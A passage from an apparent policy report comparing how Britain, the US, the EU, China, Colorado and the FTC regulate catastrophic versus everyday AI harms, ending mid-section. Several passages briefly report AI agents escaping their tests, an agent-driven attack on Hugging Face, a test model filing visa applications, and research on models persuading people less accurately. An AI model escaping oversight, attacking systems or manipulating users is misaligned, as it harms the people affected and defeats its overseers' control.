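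The other difficulty is legal. Suppose Congress passed a law on unfair automated decisions and an agency later used it to demand hacking tests of frontier models before release. Developers could argue, as the EPA now does about climate change, that Congress had a different problem in mind, and that control over the most valuable technology of the time is a major question. They might well win even if the law's wording seemed to cover the tests, and a later administration could adopt their argument without waiting to be sued.

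Legislators can reduce this risk by naming the graver danger in the law itself. The European Union did this with its AI Act, which it designed as a product-safety law and extended to the most capable general-purpose models before passing it. An American law on everyday harms could let the same agency require tests for specified catastrophic risks, even if Congress did not fund the testers until later. That would take more negotiation at the start and might lose the bill some votes. It would also give officials a power they did not yet need, a real drawback given the history of secret searches. But amending a law can take decades, as the chemicals case shows, and an agency that gets its authority by reinterpreting old words can lose it when judges or presidents change.

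## What have AI bodies founded on catastrophic risk done since?

In the first week of November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. All three began with the dangers of the most capable models, and all three have since dropped "safety" from their names. Their three-year record is short, but it gives some idea of what such bodies do for people who suffer everyday harms.

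### Britain's institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a government taskforce with an initial budget of £100 million. It was set up to test frontier models, do safety research and share what it learned, so that rapid advances in AI would not take the country by surprise. It was not a regulator, so it could not order a company to change a product.

The original plan included some everyday harms. The government said at the launch that the institute would explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* treats what came later as a significant departure from that mandate.

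On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted the government as saying the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, in a letter to a select committee published by UK Parliament (2025), Kyle said it would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

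People disagreed about how much had changed. Kyle said the new name reflected the team's long-standing priorities, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, told The Independent (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*) that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope. He feared the government no longer had a plan for a range of harms it had promised to tackle.

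The institute's launch plan included bias, but its first big set of test results, in May 2024, covered chemistry and biology, hacking, autonomous agents and the strength of models' safeguards. When it was renamed, the institute therefore seems to have dropped a plan to work on bias more than a large existing program.

Kyle also said that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, and cited the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a competition for ways to make AI systems fairer (Parallel Parliament, 2025). One of its winners set out to reduce bias in software that screens job applications, which is almost exactly the hiring case. But the competition offered only about £400,000 in total, while the institute had about £66 million a year by 2025 and more than 100 technical staff.

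That comparison leaves out the regulators that already had legal powers. In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, published audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. Some of the tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Rejected applicants in Britain could therefore turn to the Information Commissioner's Office rather than the institute.

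### What the institute took on instead

The institute's research agenda of May 2025 included criminal misuse and "human influence", meaning the ways AI can persuade, deceive or manipulate people. Its researchers and university colleagues then ran some of the largest experiments on this subject, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain and 19 language models, and published the results in *Science* that December. Participants talked with a model about a political issue, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by as much as 51%, and changes to a model's instructions by as much as 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

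The institute also studied people who rely on AI for emotional support. In a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, 8% did so every week and 4% every day. When a popular companion service stopped working, its users posted many more negative messages in an online forum, and some described symptoms resembling withdrawal.

The institute's earlier work carried over, because a team that already had access to many models and knew how to test them could study persuasion without starting from nothing. But the institute can only advise, so its survey won't protect lonely teenagers unless somebody with the power to make rules acts on it.

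The institute's technical skill was also of little use, without legal permission, for testing whether a model would produce child abuse images. Making such images is a crime in Britain even when the purpose is to test a model, so developers and child protection charities could not lawfully check. In November 2025 the government proposed a change in the law to let approved testers run such tests.

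The institute mostly took on everyday harms that testers can find by examining a general-purpose model or watching people use one. Neither method would reveal bias in one employer's screening program, so there is a practical reason to leave such cases to other bodies, regardless of ministers' views on bias.

Adding crime to the institute's work did not obviously reduce its work on extreme risks. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, the institute and its partners started a £15 million fund for alignment research. It is harder to tell whether staff who study fraud would otherwise have studied loss of control, because the totals for money and staff don't show who works on what.

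### Four summits

The summits changed far more than the institute did. The first summit was mainly about frontier models, but by the fourth, safety was one of seven themes.

| Summit | Agenda | Declaration | Main promises by companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU warn of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Let governments test new models before release |
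| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Leaders of ten countries and the EU endorse all three aims | Publish safety frameworks and set limits on severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | About 60 countries support inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and Britain do not sign | No new limits on severe risk |
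| New Delhi, February 2026 | Economic development, access, skills, science and other themes, including safe AI | More than 80 countries sign, including the US, China and Britain | Share statistics on how people use AI and test models in more languages |

The Seoul promises were the most specific. Companies agreed to name the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Twenty companies eventually signed, according to CSIS, which ranks the Seoul commitments among the mildest of the nine frameworks it compared. Ministers in Seoul also planned to work on shared thresholds for severe risk before the next summit.

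The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds. US Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* reported that Britain said the declaration lacked "practical clarity". Britain also wanted it to say more about national security. The Seoul promises had some effect, since about a dozen companies had published safety frameworks by the spring of 2025, but no summit had set up a way to make the other companies comply.

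The Paris summit drew attention to everyday harms but added little protection against them. Governments agreed to set up observatories to study AI's effects on work. A group of technology companies and foundations also launched ROOST, a nonprofit, with about $27 million. It provides free tools for finding child abuse material and other dangerous content online, and may well help some children. But the declaration created no right to challenge decisions by AI systems and gave regulators no new power to investigate them. The Bletchley declaration had already mentioned fairness, privacy and bias in general terms.

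CSIS describes the summits' new focus as sovereignty, investment and adoption, so it would be wrong to conclude that attention to everyday harms pushed out safety. People who want more data centers and faster use of AI have different aims from people who want fair hiring decisions, though both can object to an agenda made up of catastrophes. In Paris and New Delhi, the first group got much more of what it wanted.

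The safety commitments also made more progress outside the summits than inside them. CSIS finds that published safety frameworks, the central promise in Seoul, are now a common element of frontier AI laws, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Legislators in those states had other models to copy, including the companies' own policies, so the laws can't be credited to Seoul alone. Still, the summits' change of agenda does not undo a promise that is now law elsewhere. By widening their agenda, the summits lost their role in developing safety commitments, and there is no sign that people harmed by AI gained much in return.

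### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The American institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It had far less money, with Congress allowing it up to $10 million for 2024. That August it signed agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The institute also worked on some everyday harms. One project dealt with synthetic content (images, sound, video and text made by AI). Its guidance covered ways to label such content and to stop models from producing child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. This work suited the institute fairly well because developers can build many of the defenses into a model.

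After President Trump returned to office in January 2025, the institute sent its research partners a revised agreement in March. It left out AI safety, fairness and the labeling of synthetic content, and asked partners to reduce "ideological bias". Here "bias" meant the political views a model expresses, not unequal treatment of people. That July, Trump signed an order against federal use of models with "ideological biases or social agendas", as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes it.

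Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He directed it to focus on what he called demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to test foreign models. CAISI also kept testing American models, and in 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. So it lost much of its work on everyday harms but kept the work closest to catastrophic risk.

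### The order of June 2026

After Mythos appeared in April, the White House briefly considered a compulsory process. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing future models only "after they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. The order Trump signed on June 2 was much weaker. An earlier draft asked companies for 90 days of access to advanced models before release, and the final version asked for up to 30 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

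The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a voluntary process:

1. Officials develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defense of military networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
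3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of important systems can repair flaws early.

The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval. The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed ten days later, so companies had reason to wonder how voluntary the arrangement was. The order does not name CAISI. The Commerce Department takes part through the head of NIST, but the NSA makes the main technical judgement. CAISI, which was founded to test dangerous models, could therefore lose part of that job to the NSA, which is older and richer.

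Some of the order's provisions help ordinary people. It directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry would find software flaws, check them and distribute repairs. It also directed officials to make defensive tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. When a hospital repairs its software, both catastrophic attacks and everyday thefts of patient records become harder. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend this kind of resilience, and it is the clearest example in the American measures of work on catastrophic risk also reducing everyday harm.

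The order's section on crime directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing laws on identity theft, computer crime and wire fraud, but only against people who use AI to illegally access or damage a computer, or to commit another crime while doing so. If a swindler uses an AI model to write thousands of loving messages and a widower sends him $15,000, that is still fraud under existing law. But because nobody broke into a computer, the order gives prosecutors no new reason to prioritize the case.

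### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, after the summer's break-ins, Trump signed an order that tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order added no protection against any harm. The accord he signed the same day with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia has more substance. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

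*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees everyone. The accord names risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and says models should not break into other systems in unintended ways.

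Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) called it industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only a start. The accord mentions that laws may eventually make sense but sets no penalties.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it had no budget and no authority from Congress. Its task is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups. Dealing with such a range of groups could have led the force to address everyday harms.

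At its first official meeting, on October 15, the White House's AI task force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other research with dangerous uses, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force has 120 days to finish its work, until mid-February 2027.

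It is also building a system for companies to report break-ins, jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and other incidents. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The incident was not catastrophic, which suggests that the reports may include small failures of the kind nuclear regulators ignored before Three Mile Island. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate late reports, but the task force has no legal powers, so another agency would have to impose any penalty.

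On December 3 the six companies agreed to deadlines. By December 31 each must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) called the deadlines speedy. By the end of January the companies should have minimum standards for the controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. The promises are still voluntary. A company could meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, and no date applies to the end of the auditors' work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

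The table shows how these American measures seem to apply to some ordinary cases.

| Harm | June order | Accord and task force |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring program favors men | No | No |
| A swindler uses AI to write messages to victims | No, unless he also breaks into a computer | No explicit mention |
| Thieves use AI to steal records from a rural hospital | Yes, through better defenses and priority for prosecution | Partly, through monitoring of models' hacking abilities |
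| A chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide | No | Unclear |
| An AI agent files false forms on a government website | Only if someone uses it for illegal access | Probably, through incident reports |

The chatbot case is unclear because the accord covers a model's alignment in general as well as the risks it names. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, says that officials had not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls must monitor, so those areas could still include conversations with children. The accord is less likely to cover hiring, because the signers make general-purpose models and many employers buy their screening software from other companies.

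One of the task force's leaders does have power over everyday harms. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers from unfair and deceptive business practices. He was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic when he joined, but the investigation concerned AI agents that had escaped their tests. An older consumer agency was therefore helping with a newer danger, but the task force had not yet helped the agency with everyday harms.

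### Elections and industrial policy

Both institutes changed after elections, so the decision to begin with catastrophic risk may not explain this record. A Conservative government founded the British institute, and Labour renamed it seven months after winning power. Trump's administration renamed the American one less than five months after he took office, and the White House's list of achievements begins with the removal of his predecessor's AI policies.

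A change of party can't be the whole explanation, because a left-of-center government in London and a Republican one in Washington moved away from work on bias within about a month of each other. Both wanted investment and growth from AI. Kyle presented the renaming as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". It came three days after the Paris summit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*. The UK government announced an agreement with Anthropic on economic opportunities at the same time. In September 2026, Vance again said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

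Industrial policy also explains why rules on catastrophic risk stayed weak. In the United States, work on these risks got a small institute, a voluntary review and an accord without penalties. The administration resisted binding rules on both catastrophe and everyday harms. If the founding focus on catastrophe had simply crowded out everyday harms, work on catastrophic risk should have prospered.

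Electoral pressure is a less convincing explanation for the measures of autumn 2026. Politicians had reason to act, since the accord came five weeks before the midterm elections and Hashim and colleagues later reported a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. But Trippenbach and colleagues had found that messages about jobs and children moved people most, and neither subject appears in the accord's named risks or the task force's three areas. The measures match the summer's break-ins much more closely than they match voters' main worries. A quick agreement with six companies may also have been the easiest way to look active, whatever it covered.

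The founding focus probably mattered most when ministers decided what to cut. Testing for weapons and hacking survived changes of government in both countries because it was each institute's main work and governments of every party care about national security. Work on bias and synthetic content was added later or was smaller, and fewer people's jobs depended on it. When the institutes were renamed, neither had a law setting out its purposes, so Kyle could remove bias from one with an announcement and Lutnick could redirect the other the same way. Several bills now in Congress would give CAISI or a new Commerce Department regulator statutory powers. If their sponsors want such a body to keep working on any everyday harm, they would be wise to name it in the text.

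## Have AI laws written for everyday harms grown to cover catastrophic ones?

The European Union, China and Colorado began with everyday harms, writing rules about what AI does to shoppers, workers and job applicants. In 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used much older consumer law to investigate companies whose AI agents had escaped. The EU has gone furthest toward regulating catastrophic risk, and it added those rules before finishing its law on everyday harms.

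### Europe's late addition

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The draft set stricter rules for uses of AI that posed more danger to people's health, safety or rights. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set detailed duties for "high-risk" uses, including hiring, credit, education and policing.

This approach based the rules on what a system was for, which suited a program that screens job applicants but not a model that can be used for almost anything. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the EU scrambled to change the bill, according to CSIS. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on what it called foundation models. A deal that December added a chapter on general-purpose models, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

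All developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, rights or society from the abilities of the most advanced models.

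This definition is much wider than the one in California's SB 53, since it has no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Sixty suicides over a year could count. The winter blackout could also count, because the definition applies whether or not a person directed the attack.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add smaller models. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, which makes lock-in less likely than in California.

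A code of practice turns these broad duties into specific steps. Independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, a company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that limit and reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, has to show in some other way that it obeys the law.

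### The last part started first

The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The high-risk rules were due to start on the same day in 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The final text appeared on July 24, 2026, nine days before the old deadline. The table shows the current dates.

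| Rules | When they entered the text | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2021 proposal | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Negotiations, mainly 2023 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Notices for chatbots and labels for deepfakes | 2021 proposal | August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes child abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent | Omnibus, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
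| High-risk uses, including hiring, credit, education and policing | 2021 proposal | December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2021 proposal | August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The rules for general-purpose models, which were added last, have therefore overtaken the high-risk rules at the center of the original proposal. They took a little over three years to go from Parliament's vote in June 2023 to enforcement. The high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. If a screening program rejects a woman in Paris or Warsaw before then, older laws on discrimination and data protection still apply to her case.

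The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, and to delays in setting up the national bodies that would supervise high-risk systems. By March 2026, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point, a step due in August 2025, according to a Chinese business news report, Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). Parliament backed the delay by 569 votes to 45 so that guidance and standards would be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

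The rules for general-purpose models depended on neither. One office supervises a small number of companies, and the experts finished their code in less than a year. This supports the argument that a regulator can start faster when it has few companies to watch.

The delay is weaker evidence of crowding out, because the standards bodies and national governments that fell behind were not running the regime for general-purpose models. Commission staff worked on both sets of rules, so the two may have competed for their time. The Omnibus was also part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of EU law on business, so unfinished standards may not fully explain the delay.

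Some protections against everyday harm took effect quickly. The ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent started about eight months after Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus in March 2026. It covers systems made for this purpose and general image generators whose developers have not taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions. Suitable precautions include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and watching for misuse. Developers use similar methods against requests for help with weapons, so this everyday rule could improve skills that also help prevent catastrophe.

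The delay affects more than everyday harms. National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the postponed uses, so some rules on AI that helps run power grids will also start late.

### How much time did the first bill save?

The AI Act took about three years and three months from proposal to entry into force. If the EU had proposed a separate law on general-purpose models in June 2023 and moved at the same speed, it would have entered into force in September 2026, about two years after the AI Act. But the Omnibus took only eight months. A separate law that moved that quickly would have been ready before the AI Act, so covering general-purpose models in the AI Act would have saved no time.

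The true saving is probably closer to two years, since agreeing on new duties is usually harder than postponing old ones. In the three-year scheduling case, a saving of 1.4 years was enough to make everyday harms the better starting point. However, that case assumes a government finishes one regime and then uses it to build the next. The EU instead added a chapter to an unfinished bill, which saved lawmaking time but provided no experienced inspectors or working procedures.

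A lack of staff seriously limits enforcement. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, Yicai reports. The Act also may not cover such a case, because it mainly applies to models that companies put on the European market, and an internal research model drove most of that attack.

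The Omnibus may also extend oversight in the opposite direction, from catastrophic risks to everyday harms. It gives the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems whose developer, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. The office will also supervise AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it gains the powers of a product-safety inspector, including inspecting a company's premises. If a national regulator asks the office to act, the office must say within four months whether it will.

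An office that supervises the most dangerous models will therefore also deal with some everyday harms, such as a chatbot that manipulates its users. It is less likely to deal with harms from hiring software, because employers often buy that software from small companies that build on another company's model, and those cases stay with national authorities. The EU's legislators called for enough permanent expert staff to do all this work. Without them, the new duties could leave the office with too little time to test frontier models.

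### China's registry

China built its rules one technology at a time. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, issued rules on recommendation algorithms at the end of 2021. They restrict unfair price differences between customers and protect delivery workers from unreasonable schedules. Companies whose algorithms can sway public opinion must also file details about them in a government registry.

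Rules on synthetic media, such as deepfakes, followed in 2022, and rules on generative AI in 2023. Both reused the registry and a requirement that companies assess the security of their own systems. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment, compared tools like the registry to scaffolding that makes each new regulation easier to build. He thought that officials also gained know-how in the process.

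The rules took effect about six months after the public draft for recommendation algorithms, a year after it for synthetic media and four months after it for generative AI. These three cases show no steady trend, so they can't establish how much time the registry saved. The regulator was also fast because it could issue the rules without a vote in the legislature. Sheehan found that controlling information was central to all three sets of rules, so protecting consumers was only one of the regulator's aims.

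The regulator's tests reflect that history. A technical document from February 2024 lists 31 risks that companies must check for in generative AI services. They include political content the state forbids, discrimination, privacy violations and unreliable answers, but not loss of control.

A national standards committee published China's AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. Version 2.0 makes preventing loss of control one of its principles and warns that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but the framework is guidance and sets no penalties. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring of AI risks without requiring a particular test for loss of control. In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed rules for companion chatbots, including what a company must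 do when a user talks about suicide.

China's rules for everyday harms have therefore built heavily on one another, but have extended only modestly to catastrophic risk. The registry could still become useful for that purpose. Chinese officials already review many generative AI services before the public can use them, so they could add tests for hacking or biological weapons without needing a new power to delay releases. They would still need people who know how to run such tests.

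### Colorado's law that never started

Colorado is a test of whether laws on everyday harms are politically easier. Its legislature passed a law on algorithmic discrimination in May 2024, about a month after the bill appeared. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* calls it the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI systems. The law would have required companies that used AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring, to manage the risk of discrimination.

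The law was supposed to start in February 2026. After industry criticism, legislators postponed it to June 30, and it also drew a federal legal challenge, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, so the 2024 law will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

The new law concentrates on telling people when AI influences a decision, keeping records and giving people access to human review. The rejected applicant might learn that a program had scored her and get a person to look at her case. But the law drops the broad duty to manage risk, so the employer has less reason to look for a gap between men and women before somebody complains.

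Even this version does not take effect until January 1, 2027, and a lawsuit by xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* adds that the state's attorney general must write rules on disclosure by the same date. In early December 2026, more than two and a half years after the first law passed, neither law protected Colorado's residents.

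Colorado passed its first law on everyday harms easily but struggled to put it into effect. California had a somewhat similar experience with catastrophic risk, where a demanding bill failed and a lighter one became law. A law's burden on companies may therefore matter more than the kind of harm it covers. Colorado's first law also affected employers, lenders and hospitals across the state, which gave it many more potential opponents than a law on a few frontier developers would have had.

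One state's experience is not enough to settle the question. Illinois amended its civil rights law in 2024 to bar employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, and the change took effect on schedule in January 2026. Adding AI to a law employers already knew seems to have been easier than creating a new system of duties.

Neither version of Colorado's law has been extended to catastrophic risk, and little in either could be adapted to it. Records of hiring and lending decisions, for example, would not help anyone judge whether a model can attack a power grid.

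### Consumer law and escaped agents

The FTC could act on the break-ins of 2026 without waiting for a new law. It opened an investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On October 14 it sent each company a demand of more than 50 pages for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives twelve days later, and that people at other AI companies received similar demands.

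This was a change for the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson. In 2024 he objected when the agency acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, because he thought it wrong to punish a developer for how other people might misuse a general tool. Under his leadership, the FTC later canceled its order against the company. Ferguson now argues that companies are responsible for what their agents do, and that the government should try existing laws before writing new ones. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, traces his new position to the attack on Hugging Face.

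The main law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". According to the FTC's (2025) memo on its powers, a practice is deceptive if it involves an important claim or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh.

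These words cover some of the recent incidents fairly easily. According to *美国前沿模型面临“安全执法”*, a Chinese legal commentary (郑, 2026), OpenAI admitted that 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users had been sent outside the company. If a company had promised to keep such images private, the FTC could call the promise deceptive. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the agency could also enforce the promises that six companies made in the September accord. That would give the voluntary accord some legal force, but it might also lead companies to promise less.

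The attack on Hugging Face is harder to bring under consumer law, which does not require proof of intent, because the FTC would have to show an injury to consumers and the direct victim was another company. Hacking law may fit no better. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that the main federal statute requires a person to access a computer intentionally, which is difficult to prove when an agent chose the target.

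In the blackout case, the households without heat are consumers who could not have avoided the injury. The unfairness test also covers injury that is "likely", so the FTC might act before an attack if a developer released a dangerous model with no safeguards. But the developer could quote Ferguson's own objection in the Rytr case.

The FTC's powers have other limits that matter for catastrophic risk:

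- It has no general power to require tests or approval before a release. It can ask a court for an injunction if it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or is about to.
- It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. Fines generally require the company to have broken an earlier order or a specific rule, or to have knowingly done something that the FTC had already ruled unlawful in another case.
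- Before it starts to write a rule on an unfair practice, it must have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent". That suits a common kind of fraud much better than a disaster that has never happened.
- The law defines the corporations it covers as businesses run for profit, which could complicate action against a nonprofit developer.

A broad power can also be used selectively. Anthropic warned investors that it expected the government to keep scrutinizing it disproportionately, and it was the only company the FTC confirmed by name when the agency demanded testimony. Other companies received demands too, so this does not prove unfair treatment, but the suspicion is hard to dispel when the test is as open as "unfair".

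By October 25 the FTC had announced no violation or penalty. So far, the legal powers and investigators it uses for everyday harms have carried over, but not a team that can test a frontier model. Those powers and investigators let the agency demand documents within months of the first reports. The investigation could still lead to stronger controls if a company settled. FTC settlements often last 20 years and can require regular outside assessments, and a company that breaks one can face fines. But a settlement would bind only the company that signed it, and only after its agents had caused trouble.

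## Can a law on catastrophic risk block laws on everyday harms?

One set of laws usually crowds out another by using up staff, money or a legislature's time. In the United States, a federal law on catastrophic risk could also block state laws on everyday harms through its wording alone. Congress can set a floor, which lets states pass stricter laws, or a ceiling, which preempts those laws. Under a broad ceiling, a state could have the votes, staff and money for a law on children's chatbots and still be unable to enforce it.

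There is a reasonable case for a ceiling on some state rules. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a state that dictates how to train it in effect makes a rule for the other 49. A rule on how employers in Illinois use hiring software has much less effect in Ohio. But legislators then have to define where training ends and use begins, and many state laws cover both.

### Frontier laws in the states

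Without federal interference, states passed both kinds of law. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, having just signed laws on labeling AI-made images, sound and video (SB 942) and disclosing training data (AB 2013). In 2025 he signed SB 53 and, two weeks later, SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine.

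On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots and a bill on automated decisions about workers. He objected mainly that they were too broad, much as he had when he vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier. He did not base either of the new vetoes on SB 53.

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and the governor signed the state's frontier law, the RAISE Act, in December. Illinois had already barred employers from using AI to discriminate when it passed its frontier law, SB 315, in 2026. So all three states with frontier laws also have laws on everyday harms.

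In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the National Conference of State Legislatures. Only California, with SB 53, and New York, with the RAISE Act, passed frontier safety laws that year. The total includes minor measures, and we can't tell from it what legislators would have done with the time they spent on those two laws. Still, two laws are unlikely to have displaced many others.

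### Preemption without a frontier law

The first big attempt to stop state AI laws was unrelated to catastrophic risk. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium to a budget bill. It would have kept states from enforcing most laws that limit AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, including hiring decisions. A compromise cut the period to five years, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, as the Future of Privacy Forum recounts. Bullock notes that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with essentially nothing.

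*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers made another attempt that November. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose it. Preemption was also dividing Congress over two broad bills on children's online safety, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. So a law on everyday harms can also limit what states may require, as the 2016 chemicals reform did.

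In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that pressured states with AI laws, partly through federal broadband money, but exempted child safety. Frontier AI bills, which address catastrophic risk, then stalled or changed under federal pressure in Nebraska, Florida and Utah, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. These states turned to the everyday harm from companion chatbots as a safer subject.

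The exemption did not help people with other complaints. Missouri's broad AI liability bill drew warnings that the state could lose $900 million in broadband funds.

### The bargain of June 2026

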